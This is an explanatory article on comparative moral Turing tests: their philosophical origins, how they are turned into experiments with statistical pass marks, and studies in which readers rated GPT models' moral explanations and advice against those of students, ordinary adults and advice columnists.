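# Comparative moral Turing tests: how people rate, recognise and follow AI moral judgement

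## What is a moral Turing test, and what does the comparative version ask?

A moral Turing test (MTT) is an experiment in which people try to tell a machine's moral judgements from a human's. The machine passes if they do no better than chance. In a comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), people compare two agents, one human and one machine, and say which is less moral. The machine passes if they do not pick it significantly more often than they pick the human. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed both tests in 2000, when no computer could hold a sensible conversation about right and wrong. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, have since made the tests practical. The results now matter outside philosophy too, because anyone can ask a chatbot a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to lock a four-year-old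 in her room during a timeout.

That question about the four-year-old comes from *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024). They knew of no earlier systematic trial of either test. They showed American adults pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by an AI. In one case, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. Each writer had to explain why this is or is not wrong.

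In answer A, roughly, the act is wrong because the man hurt an innocent person, who suffers badly whether or not the gun goes off. His intentions were also bad from the start, since he robbed someone hard-working to feed an addiction. In answer B, the act is wrong because the man threatens the passer-by's life with force and intimidation, which violates a right to safety and personal autonomy. His plan to spend the money on drugs makes it worse because it continues a cycle of addiction and harm. Which answer shows better moral judgement, and which did the machine write?

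A university student wrote A, and GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, wrote B. Readers who guessed correctly may have gone by vocabulary, since few people say "personal autonomy" when they talk about a mugging. Both writers condemn the robbery, so readers who preferred one answer must have had a reason other than its conclusion. The student calls the victim hard-working and treats the robbery as complete, and neither detail is in the case. GPT-4 stays a little closer to the facts, though it adds the cycle of addiction. It is hard to say whether these differences show better moral judgement or just tidier prose, and the same doubt applies to most of the experiments that followed.

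### Turing's imitation game

Moral Turing tests descend from a game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. He reasoned that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. His game avoids having to define thinking. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a computer, and has a limited time to work out which is which. If the computer escapes detection often enough, it has shown that it can imitate a human being in conversation.

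Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the computer after five minutes of questions. The moral version has a much stricter standard, because any identification rate reliably above chance counts against the machine.

Turing also saw that a computer might give itself away by being too accurate. An interrogator could set some arithmetic problems and identify the computer by its lack of errors. He replied that a computer built to play the game would make mistakes on purpose. This is harmless in arithmetic but awkward in a moral test, where the computer would have to give wrong moral answers on purpose.

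### From conversation to conduct

Allen came to machine ethics from the philosophy of mind, where he had worked mostly on animal cognition, and he brought in his colleague Varner, an ethicist. Their paper with Zinser, *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), dealt largely with the technical question of whether a computer could carry out the reasoning that an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's requires. Anyone who tries to build an artificial moral agent also needs a way to tell when they have succeeded. This is difficult because Kant's followers judge an act by the principle behind it, while Bentham's judge it by its effects on everyone's happiness, and the two sides are unlikely to agree soon.

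Turing had faced the same kind of deadlock over "thinking", and the three philosophers borrowed his way around it. They first proposed running the standard Turing test with the conversation restricted to morality. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, quotes the pass rule from their paper: if human interrogators "cannot identify the machine at above chance accuracy", the machine is a moral agent "on this criterion". With that qualification, Allen and his co-authors offered a working standard that people with different ethical theories could all apply, and left open whether it captured everything moral agency involves.

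They immediately objected that a test by conversation rewards whoever talks well, so a decent person who is bad with words might do worse than a smooth scoundrel. A Kantian might accept this, since for Kant a good agent must act from the right kind of reasoning, and talk is some evidence of reasoning. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, has no reason to care how well the agent explains them. The utilitarian view fits common sense here, since many people regard small children, and even dogs, as moral agents of a sort, though neither can explain their reasons.

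So they proposed a second form of the test, based on actions instead of talk. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to who did what removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance would allow. Eloquence no longer helps, but removing the clues can hide morally important differences. A person who goes back into a burning building risks her life, while a robot risks only hardware, yet the two actions look equally brave when the reader doesn't know who did which.

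Allen and his co-authors had a different worry, that a machine might stand out because it consistently behaves *better* than a human would in the same situation. Suppose an interrogator presents a series of cases about lost wallets, and the human hands in most of them while the machine hands in every one. The interrogator could identify the machine by its spotless record, so it would fail the test for being honest. Turing's solution for a machine that was too good at sums was to have it make deliberate mistakes, which here would mean keeping a wallet now and then. No one wants to build a machine that does that, so a test that gives engineers a reason to build one is measuring the wrong thing.

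### The comparative rule

In the comparative test, the interrogator reads the same kind of paired descriptions but judges whether one agent is less moral than the other, instead of identifying which is the machine. The machine passes unless the interrogator picks it as the less moral agent more often than they pick the human, by more than chance would explain.

The two rules can give opposite results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an interrogator reads 100 pairs and correctly identifies the machine in 80 of them because it behaves so well. The machine fails any test of indistinguishability. If the same interrogator instead has to name the less moral agent in each pair, they might choose the machine 20 times and the human 80 times, so the machine passes the comparative test. It would also pass if the two were chosen equally often.

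Later writers have interpreted the rule differently. Aharoni and colleagues state it much as above, requiring the machine's moral quality to equal or exceed the human's. In *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) use the comparison to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral across a set of ethically relevant situations", and they see it as a tool for assessing risk while engineers are still designing a robot. Their test is much stricter than the one Allen and colleagues proposed, because a machine that only matched people would pass the original but fail theirs.

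Both readings keep the appeal of Turing's game, because the interrogators apply their own standards and nobody has to choose between Kant and Bentham before the test begins. But the result then depends on who the interrogators are. If they share a moral blind spot, a machine with the same blind spot will look fine to them, and one without it may look odd or even immoral.

### What the authors doubted about their own test

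One of Allen, Varner and Zinser's reservations about the comparative test is that it combines results from a whole series of comparisons. A machine can therefore do something that every interrogator condemns, and that is worse than what the human did in the same situation, yet still pass because of its other conduct. People do not usually judge one another this way, and they would be unlikely to judge a machine this way either.

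The authors considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not come out worse than the human in *any* single comparison. This deals with the atrocity, but almost any agent would also fail over a long enough series, because moral judgements vary from person to person. Even a thoroughly decent human being would probably fail when compared with another. The test seems to need a rule that gives extra weight to grave wrongs, but somebody would have to decide which wrongs are grave, and that brings back some of the ethical disagreement the test was supposed to avoid.

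Their other main reservation is that the test uses human beings as the standard, and human beings often behave badly. People tolerate a certain amount of bad behaviour and error in each other, but it is much less clear that they should tolerate it in a machine, let alone design it in. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm make a similar argument about safety. They argue that people who depend on robots will want them to be more reliable and less easily distracted than humans, so a machine that is exactly as fallible as its makers is not good enough.

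How serious this objection is depends on what the test is used to decide. Matching ordinary people seems about the right standard for whether a machine counts as a moral agent at all, since ordinary people are the one example everyone accepts. But a hospital or court learns rather little from that result when deciding whether to let a machine make a certain kind of decision, and the useful comparison is with the doctor or judge who would otherwise make it. Scale also matters, because one person's lapse affects the people nearby, while a fault in a widely used model recurs wherever someone asks it the same sort of question.

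The result also depends on which situations the testers choose. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who had in mind robots that reason from formal rules, concluded that it will probably always be possible to find special cases, outside the setting a system was designed for, in which it does not pass. LLMs work quite differently, but for them too, a pass covers only the kinds of case in the test. A pass on ten textbook wrongs such as armed robbery is weak evidence of how an LLM would handle a quarrel over an inheritance, where the hard part may be noticing that there is a moral problem.

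Arnold and Scheutz (2016) go further than the test's inventors did, arguing in *Against the moral Turing test* that no test of this kind is enough for the ethical evaluation of an autonomous system. Bohn defends the idea in *The Moral Turing Test*.

### From actions back to words

The comparative test of 2000 was about what agents do, whereas the experiments with LLMs mostly compare what people and models write. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 each explained in a few sentences what was wrong with somebody else's conduct. Aharoni and colleagues call their version a "modified" moral Turing test and acknowledge the changes. Unlike Turing's interrogator, their participants could not question the two writers, and GPT-4 was not told to pose as a human. The researchers wanted to approximate how many people encounter these systems, in a single brief exchange, much as they would use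 a search engine.

The modern experiments ask Allen and his co-authors' comparative question about written passages, which is a sensible choice for studying chatbots. But Allen and his co-authors turned to actions because a test made of words favours the articulate, and fluent prose is a chatbot's greatest strength. When a model passes a comparative test on written answers, the result is evidence that readers find its moral commentary no worse than a person's, but it doesn't show how the model would act if it had a decision to carry out.

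Written judgements also have two parts that need to be separated. The **verdict** is the answer itself, such as whether an act is wrong or whether to do it. The **justification** is the writer's reasoning for that answer. In the robbery pair, the verdicts are identical and only the justifications differ, so a reader's preference must be based on the reasoning or the style.

In other cases, people disagree about the verdict. In a **sacrificial dilemma**, harming one person would save several. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Someone making a **utilitarian judgement** picks the option with the best total outcome, even if that harms someone. In the trolley problem, that means diverting the trolley. When two answers to such a dilemma reach different verdicts, a reader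 may rate one higher simply because they agree with its verdict. A high rating therefore doesn't mean the same thing here as in the robbery case.

### Rated, recognised, followed

Experimenters can ask whether people rate an AI's moral judgement well, whether they recognise where it came from, and whether they follow it, in the sense that it changes what they believe or do. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The cleanest way to test the first is a blind rating, in which people judge the quality of a passage without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. The second is source identification, the task in the original MTT.

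A machine can pass the comparative test and fail the original one if people think its answers are excellent but can tell that a machine wrote them. GPT-4 did this in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. The reverse can happen when readers consistently rate the machine's answer lower but can't tell which answer is the machine's, because they wrongly attribute its faults to a human writer.

Neither kind of test measures whether people follow the advice. A reader can admire a passage about honesty and still lie, or take a chatbot's word on a family dispute without judging its reasoning. Philosophers call the second behaviour **moral deference**, which is adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself. Suppose someone reads GPT-4's answer on the robbery and comes to see that threatening a person's life is wrong in itself, even if the gun never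 goes off. That person has learned a reason and could now defend the view without help. Someone who can say only that the chatbot called it wrong has deferred. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire that records only verdicts.

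## How is the comparison turned into an experiment with a pass mark?

Allen, Varner and Zinser set out their comparative rule in a few sentences. Anyone who wants to use it in an experiment still has to decide whose answers the machine's are compared with, who reads them, what the readers judge, and how lopsided their choices must be before the machine fails. Each decision can make the test easier or harder for the machine to pass, sometimes by enough to reverse the result.

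### Who writes and who judges

The easiest way to tilt the comparison in a machine's favour is to use weak human answers. Aharoni and colleagues collected theirs from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. For each question, two trained raters picked the strongest of several dozen student answers, whereas the researchers kept GPT-4's first answer. This selection favoured the humans, though they were still beginners writing a few sentences each. The raters also gave credit for answers they agreed with, so their own moral views influenced which human answers were chosen.

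Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, did no such picking. They recruited thirty people online to answer 60 cases each, and dropped only the answers without a clear yes or no. Their human answers are therefore closer to what ordinary people write, presumably including some written with little effort.

A professional sets a higher standard for the model to meet. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. They report that Dillion and colleagues used both the columnist and a representative sample of people. One columnist can't represent a whole profession, though, and a judge who dislikes his manner will give the human side a lower rating. The model may also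 have been trained on the expert's published answers. Meincke and colleagues avoided this by using only dilemmas that the newspaper printed after GPT-4's release.

Who should judge depends on what the result is for. Members of the public can show whether the public would accept a chatbot's advice, but they may miss a subtle flaw in an argument. Meincke and colleagues therefore added business students and a panel of 17 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, of whom 11 made paired choices. A panel that small can reliably detect only a large difference between the two sources, and under the original rule an undetected difference counts as a pass.

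### What the judges read and rate

Most designs show each judge either two answers to the same case or one answer at a time. Paired choices are good at detecting small differences, but they don't show how small the differences are. If every judge finds the AI's answer very slightly better, the AI wins 100% of the paired choices, whereas if judges rate single answers from 1 to 7, the averages might be 5.1 and 5.0. Paired choices can also hide the fact that both answers are bad, because judges still have to choose one. Meincke and colleagues used both designs in their pilot study, asking some judges to rate the usefulness of single pieces of advice and others to choose the more useful of two.

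Judges also need to know whether they are rating the verdict or the justification, because a single rating of a whole passage mixes the two. Garcia and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each, then averaged the replies. The score was 1 if a judge agreed with both, 0.5 if they agreed with one and 0 if they agreed with neither, so agreeing only with the verdict gave the same score as agreeing only with the justification. An experimenter interested in reasoning can keep the two scores separate, or pair only answers that reach the same verdict.

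The result also depends on what the judges are asked. Aharoni and colleagues asked ten questions about each pair, rather than which agent was less moral, and combined the replies into one overall score. The questions included which response the judge agreed with more and which writer seemed more trustworthy, fair, compassionate or intelligent. Some of these qualities are only loosely related to morality, so a clever but heartless answer could get the higher overall score by doing better on intelligence and rationality, despite losing on compassion. Meincke and colleagues chose usefulness, which suits advice but could reward an answer for helping somebody get away with doing wrong.

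Researchers also try to make the AI and human answers more alike in style. Without a limit, GPT-4 wrote much longer answers than the students, so Aharoni and colleagues capped its answers at 600 characters. They also corrected grammar on both sides and cut phrases such as "in my opinion". Meincke and colleagues gave the model a sample of the columnist's writing to imitate. For one set of answers, Garcia and colleagues had a model rewrite the AI's justifications in simple language, in under 120 characters and with occasional spelling mistakes.

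Matching the style of the answers makes it easier to attribute a preference to the reasoning, but it can also damage that reasoning. A justification with two considerations and an exception may not fit in 120 characters. The edited answers also differ from what a chatbot's users would see. Experimenters should therefore leave the style alone if they want to know how people react to the product, and match it as far as the content allows if they want to know whether the product reasons well.

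### When judges learn that an AI is involved

Judges who know that an AI wrote some of the answers may try to spot them, and mark down any they suspect. Aharoni and colleagues first collected the ratings without mentioning the AI. They then asked the judges who they thought had written the passages. The options were various kinds of student and "some other source", so a judge who suspected a machine could say so without being prompted. After that, they told the judges about the AI, showed them the same pairs again and asked which answer came from a computer.

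Garcia and colleagues told their judges about the AI at the start and paid a small bonus for each correct guess. Each judge guessed the source of an answer and said whether they agreed with it, so the researchers could compare agreement with belief about the source. The drawback is that either response could have influenced the other. A judge might disagree with an answer because it seems to come from a machine, or decide it comes from a machine because they disagree with it.

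Random assignment can separate the two. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The second read both pieces of advice with labels showing who wrote each, and the third read the same advice without labels. Since the second and third groups differed only in the labels, any gap between their choices must come from the labels or from chance. The first group is harder to compare with the others because it chose which source to hear from, while they chose the more useful of two texts.

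### Why the original rule favours small studies

Whether the AI passes depends on a significance test of the judges' choices. Suppose judges make 200 paired choices and call the AI the less moral agent in 108 of them, or 54%. If they had no preference, the expected count would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The AI's count is 8 above that, so its *z* score, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, is 8 ÷ 7.07, or about 1.13. By convention, a result is significant when *z* is beyond 1.96, so this difference is not significant and the AI passes.

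Another team collects 2,000 choices and also gets 54%. The count is 1,080, which is 80 more than expected, and the standard deviation is about 22.4. That makes *z* about 3.6, so the AI fails. Judges picked the AI at the same rate in both studies, and the results differ only because the second study collected more choices.

| Paired choices | Most times judges can call the AI less moral before it fails | Share |
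|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,043 | 52.2% |
| 20,000 | 10,138 | 50.7% |

The rule treats a failure to find a difference as if it meant there is no difference. Small studies often miss real differences, so a company could make its chatbot more likely to pass by recruiting fewer judges. A huge study, on the other hand, would fail a machine for a difference too small to matter.

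A standard statistical correction can make this test easier for the machine to pass. Researchers who test ten qualities separately usually use a stricter cut-off for significance, because running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Aharoni and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by ten. This is sensible when researchers are trying to show that a difference exists, but here the machine passes when no significant difference appears. With 200 choices, judges could call the AI less moral 119 times on any one quality without the AI failing.

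Ties are also a problem if judges can answer "no preference", as they could in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. Suppose 200 comparisons produce 100 ties, 60 votes that the AI is less moral and 40 that the human is. If the analyst drops the ties, 60 of the remaining 100 votes go against the AI, which gives a *z* of 2.0, and the AI fails. If the analyst splits the ties evenly, 110 of 200 votes go against the AI, which gives a *z* of 1.4, and it passes. The experimenters need to decide how to count ties before they see the votes.

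### A margin fixed in advance

A better rule starts from the range of true rates consistent with the data. If judges find the AI less moral in 108 of 200 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is 54% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200), or roughly 47% to 61%. The judges may therefore slightly favour the AI or find it less moral in about six comparisons out of ten, and reporting only a "pass" would leave out this uncertainty.

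Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is not appreciably worse than an established one. Before the trial begins, they choose a **non-inferiority margin**, the largest shortfall they will accept. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

Suppose the experimenters decide beforehand that they will tolerate a rate of up to 60%. The study with 200 choices has an interval that reaches almost 61%, so the AI doesn't pass. The study doesn't show that the AI is unacceptable either, so the result is inconclusive. The study with 2,000 choices has an interval of about 52% to 56%, so the AI passes. Judges find the AI less moral slightly more often than they find the human less moral, but the difference is within the agreed margin. This reverses both earlier results,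 and a larger study now gives an AI within the limit a better chance of passing. If judges had no preference, about 200 choices would give the AI an 80% chance of passing with a 60% limit. A 55% limit would require nearly 800 choices for the same chance.

Experimenters can't use statistics alone to decide where the margin should go, because it depends on how the chatbot will be used. A limit of 60% might be fine for a chatbot that comments on table manners but far too loose for one that advises a hospital. Experimenters should set the limit before seeing the results, because someone who had already seen the smaller study's interval could set it at 61% and announce a pass.

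Meincke and colleagues did part of this with their usefulness ratings. They tested for a difference and also used the 95% interval to work out how large an advantage for the columnist they could rule out. Such a bound becomes a pass mark if researchers state beforehand how large an advantage would matter.

All these sums assume that the choices are independent. They rarely are, and ignoring this can make a study look much more precise than it is. If 20 people make 10 choices each, someone who dislikes the AI's manner may vote against it all ten times. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between choices by the same person means that 200 choices provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones, which widens the interval to roughly 44% to 64%. Choices about the same case can also be correlated, because one unusually bad answer can lead everyone who reads it to vote the same way. Meincke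 and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between dilemmas.

### Scoring guesses about the source

Judges in the original MTT see one human answer and one AI answer and say which is the AI's, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. If judges see one answer at a time, guessing gives 50% only if half the answers come from each source. If 80 out of 100 answers were human, a judge could get 80% right by calling everything human.

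Judges usually find pairs easier than single answers, because they only have to decide which of the two seems more machine-like. With a single answer, they have to compare it with a general idea of how machines write. Signal detection theory, the standard theory of such judgements, measures a judge's ability to tell the sources apart by *d*′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of text make, in standard deviations. A judge with a *d*′ of 1 and no bias would get about 69% of single answers right, but about 76% of pairs. A score of 70% on pairs therefore shows less ability to tell the sources apart than 70% on single answers.

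*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* used both formats. Participants judged 96 texts one at a time and picked the human comment in 48 pairs of social media comments. The pairs contained different material from the single texts, so a gap between the two scores could reflect the material as well as the format.

Another problem with single answers is that some people call nearly all of them human. Pairs prevent this by forcing the judge to call one answer human and the other AI. With single answers, researchers have to measure the habit separately. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* applies the method to recorded speech. It scores a hit when a listener calls a human voice human, and a false alarm when a listener calls an AI voice human. The same scoring works for moral judgements. Here are three invented judges who each read 100 human and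 100 AI answers.

| Judge | Hits: human answers called human | False alarms: AI answers called human | Correct overall | *d*′ (ability) | *c* (habit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "human" to most things | 80 | 80 | 50% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Tells them apart, no habit | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Tells them apart, leans towards "human" | 90 | 50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

To get *d*′, researchers convert each rate into a *z* score, its position on a bell curve, and subtract the false-alarm score from the hit score. The habit, *c*, is the average of the two *z* scores with the sign reversed, so a negative value means a leaning towards "human". The judge in the top row recognises 80% of the human answers but calls just as many AI answers human, so the 80% is no evidence that they can tell the sources apart. The other two judges have the same overall accuracy, but the one who leans towards "human"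 is better at telling the sources apart and loses accuracy because of that leaning.

The pass mark for identification has the same weakness as the comparative rule, because a small study may fail to detect a real ability to spot the machine. Aharoni and colleagues therefore calculated that they needed at least 197 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, equivalent to a 60:40 split in the guesses. Another option is a fixed limit. *Replacing the Orchestra?*, a listening test of sampled against live orchestral sound, used Turing's 70% figure and counted the imitation as successful if listeners were right less often than that. If judges spotted an AI's moral answers 65% of the time, the AI would pass by that standard but fail in any reasonably large MTT.

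## Do people prefer AI moral reasoning when they do not know its source?

People usually prefer AI moral reasoning when they don't know its source, but not by much. In most blind ratings published since 2023, readers preferred a GPT model's moral writing to that of university students, ordinary Americans and professional advice columnists. Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the two best-known had only American raters.

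### GPT-4 against the best student answers

The robbery example comes from an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, which used ten cases of bad behaviour. Five were moral transgressions, which usually hurt somebody and which people consider wrong regardless of local rules. They included the robbery, shooting a dog, setting a fire and hitting a pizza boy. In the other five, someone broke only a social convention, such as by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with their fingers in a restaurant. Every rater read the same ten pairs of passages, each with GPT-4's answer next to the one picked from the students' work.

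The researchers recruited US adults to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 who agreed to take part, 64 didn't finish and 13 failed a check on attention or comprehension, which left 286 for the analysis. The abstract gives the sample as 299, apparently the count before the researchers removed those 13.

For each pair, raters judged which writer showed more of each of ten qualities, such as intelligence, or said they had no preference. Choosing GPT-4 scored −1, choosing the student scored +1, and no preference scored 0. For each quality, a rater's scores were added across the ten pairs, giving a total between −10 (always GPT-4) and +10 (always the student). The rater's overall score was the average of these ten totals.

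In the table, negative scores favour GPT-4. The median overall score was −1.40. With no ties, a rater would get that score by choosing GPT-4 in 5.7 of ten pairs and the student in 4.3. With four ties, the split would be 3.7 to 2.3.

| Quality | Median | Mean | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −3 | −2.96 | Yes |
| More rational | −2 | −2.40 | Yes |
| Rater agrees more | −2 | −2.10 | Yes |
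| More trustworthy | −1 | −1.54 | Yes |
| More virtuous | −1 | −1.17 | Yes |
| Fairer | −1 | −1.12 | Yes |
| Better person | −1 | −1.08 | Yes |
| Less emotional | 0 | −0.34 | No |
| Less biased | 0 | −0.21 | No |
| More compassionate | 0 | 0.01 | No |

GPT-4's biggest leads were in intelligence and rationality. The median rater chose GPT-4 in only one more pair than the student on the two questions closest to what Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted interrogators to judge: which writer was more virtuous and which was the better person. GPT-4 and the student tied on compassion. The difference in bias was significant at the usual 5% threshold, but not at the stricter one the researchers used. They also counted a less emotional passage as better, though some readers may feel that a person who can discuss the shooting of a dog without emotion has missed something.

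Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, with an *r* of 0.64. They calculated *r* from the *z* score and the number of raters, so it mostly reflects how consistently the raters shared a preference and doesn't measure how strong each rater's preference was. If almost every rater preferred GPT-4 very slightly, *r* would still be large.

The preference was stronger for the moral transgressions (median −0.90 on a scale from −5 to +5) than for the conventional ones (−0.40). The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its answers to the moral cases more impartially and with more nuance than the students did. There may also be more to write about an armed robbery than about table manners, which gives a fluent writer more room to do well.

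The sample of raters was reasonably large, but ten passages are a small sample of GPT-4's moral writing. The researchers' analysis treated the ten cases as fixed, but other cases, or other answers to the same cases, might have produced a wider or narrower gap.

The ratings seem to have been blind. When the researchers asked who had written the passages, 153 of the 286 raters said undergraduates, and only seven (2.5%) suggested an AI. But the raters rarely used chatbots, and the researchers designed the study in early 2023, so raters in a repeat of the study now would probably be more likely to suspect an AI.

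After the researchers revealed that a computer wrote one passage in each pair, raters identified GPT-4's passage reliably more often than chance in nine of the ten pairs. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, for a case about trying on a shirt in a shop. In the tenth pair, about the fire, 58% chose correctly, just short of the stricter statistical threshold. The median rater got seven of the ten pairs right, and 80.1% of raters got more than half right. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. They suspect that the quality of GPT-4's answers helped raters identify them.

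### GPT-4o against a professional ethicist

Outperforming first-year philosophy students is a modest achievement for a model trained on a good deal of philosophy. Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray (2025) compared GPT models with a representative sample of Americans in their first study and with Appiah in their second.

In the first study, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgements by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often. The differences were small, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also describes the model's ratings as only "slightly superior", though it says both studies used GPT-4o. If The Decoder is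 right about the model, people rated even an early chatbot's moral explanations at least as highly as those of other people.

The second study used 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column and 900 raters, who rated GPT-4o's advice higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy. The Decoder reports no significant difference on nuance, but the Scientific American opinion piece *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* lists it among the qualities on which raters preferred LLMs. A philosopher's training should arguably help most with nuance, so a tie there would be more impressive than a win on, say, politeness. It would also be harder to interpret, because a lay reader may not notice the distinction that makes an answer nuanced.

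In both studies, the GPT models passed the comparative test, but raters often recognised their text as the AI's. GPT-4 had the same result against the students. Dillion and her co-authors also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. This could explain some of its advantage, though they concluded that it wasn't the only factor.

A problem specific to the second study, as Meincke and colleagues point out, is that some of the columns may be old enough to have been in GPT-4o's training data. If so, the model might have learned Appiah's reasoning about a dilemma and presented it in a style that raters liked better. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Meincke and colleagues' pilot avoided the problem and readers still chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's in 57% of blind comparisons.

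Together, these experiments show that American readers who don't know the source find a GPT model's short moral explanations and advice at least as good as the human alternatives, and typically slightly better. The model therefore passes the comparative test as its inventors framed it. They recognised, though, that a model can pass overall and still fail in individual cases, which matters to someone who asks for advice about a dying parent and receives only one answer.

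### What the choice of human writer changes

In the comparison with students, readers preferred GPT-4's paragraph to a good student's. A representative sample is closer to the standard of ordinary human morality that the comparative test was meant to apply. But most of its members are not practised writers, so a model that writes polished prose has an advantage over them. Appiah is a practised writer, and he is closer to the person an AI adviser might replace.

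The studies so far can't show whether the AI's lead shrinks against better human writers, because the AI model changed along with the writers. GPT-3.5-turbo was compared with members of the public, and the much stronger GPT-4o with Appiah. The tasks also differed. The students explained why somebody else's conduct was wrong, while Appiah advised people on what to do next. To measure the effect of the human writer, an experimenter would have to give the same cases to students, ordinary adults and ethicists, and compare all their answers with one model's.

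Appiah is also just one columnist, and a magazine column has to interest thousands of readers besides the person who sent the letter, so his answers may not be the ones that raters find most helpful. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, had already tested a broader group of columnists. They took 50 letters from ten advice columns, including The Ethicist, Miss Manners and Ask a Manager, and gave each of about 400 people one letter with two unlabelled answers, one by GPT-4 and one by the columnist.

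People found GPT-4's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful than the columnists', and better overall. But GPT-4's answers were about twice as long, averaging 281 words to the columnists' 142. Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with about 400 more people, this time telling GPT-4 to make each answer no longer than the columnist's. The preferences held, so length alone can't explain them. However, many of the letters were probably about etiquette or office life, where less is at stake morally than in a typical letter to The Ethicist.

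The advantage in empathy contrasts with the result for compassion, where GPT-4 had no advantage over the students. The difference may come from the task. A person who writes to an advice column is in some distress, which an adviser can acknowledge before answering, while explaining why armed robbery is wrong doesn't involve comforting anyone. Ratings of an AI's warmth in one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its warmth in another.

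Not every comparison has favoured the AI. Garcia and colleagues found no overall difference in how often judges agreed with AI and human answers, though the judges knew that some answers came from an AI.

### Whether the raters are good judges

Dillion and her co-authors wrote in their preprint that LLMs "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* asked several researchers about the findings, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, was unconvinced. He said that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right answer, and that a crowd worker who reads quickly may struggle to accept an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average crowd worker's judgement is more reliable than Appiah's.

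This is a serious objection to the claim about expertise. A good ethicist will sometimes tell people something unwelcome, or make a point that takes a second reading to appreciate, and people who rate answers quickly will mark down both. If patients rated doctors this way, a doctor who readily prescribed antibiotics might outscore one who explained why they wouldn't help.

Even if Marcus is right, the finding that people prefer the AI's answers still stands. If anything, his objection makes it more worrying, because the people who use chatbots for advice also read quickly and aren't ethicists. His argument also applies to the comparative test, which relies on the interrogators' moral standards. If those standards aren't good enough to assess Appiah, they probably aren't good enough to assess a machine either.

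One response is to ask better-qualified judges. The expert panel in the pilot by Meincke and colleagues chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. Only 11 people made those choices, so the result neither supports nor rules out the idea that experts would see through the AI's advice.

Christian Terwiesch, a co-author of that study, raised a different concern in Scientific American. He said that the appeal of an LLM's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the students' lower ratings to style. Hiding the source prevents prejudice about it from affecting the ratings, but style can still affect them.

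Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, took the opposite view from Marcus. He told the magazine that LLMs reason about morality far better than the average person, because a person can learn from only a limited number of books and social experiences, whereas an LLM "basically knows the Internet". Wide reading would help a model think of considerations that a student overlooks, which fits GPT-4's high scores for intelligence. It is less clear that reading more helps anyone decide which of two conflicting considerations should take priority.

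### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, but no published experiment appears to have used a model from 2025 or 2026 to repeat the comparisons with students, the public or Appiah. Several studies come close to doing this.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested a wider range of models, though none much newer than GPT-4o. Raters compared human answers with those of several LLMs, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on five aspects of moral reasoning across 12 short cases. GPT-4o did significantly better than the humans on four of the five aspects, and no model did significantly worse on any. The preference for AI answers found with GPT models is therefore probably not limited to OpenAI's products.

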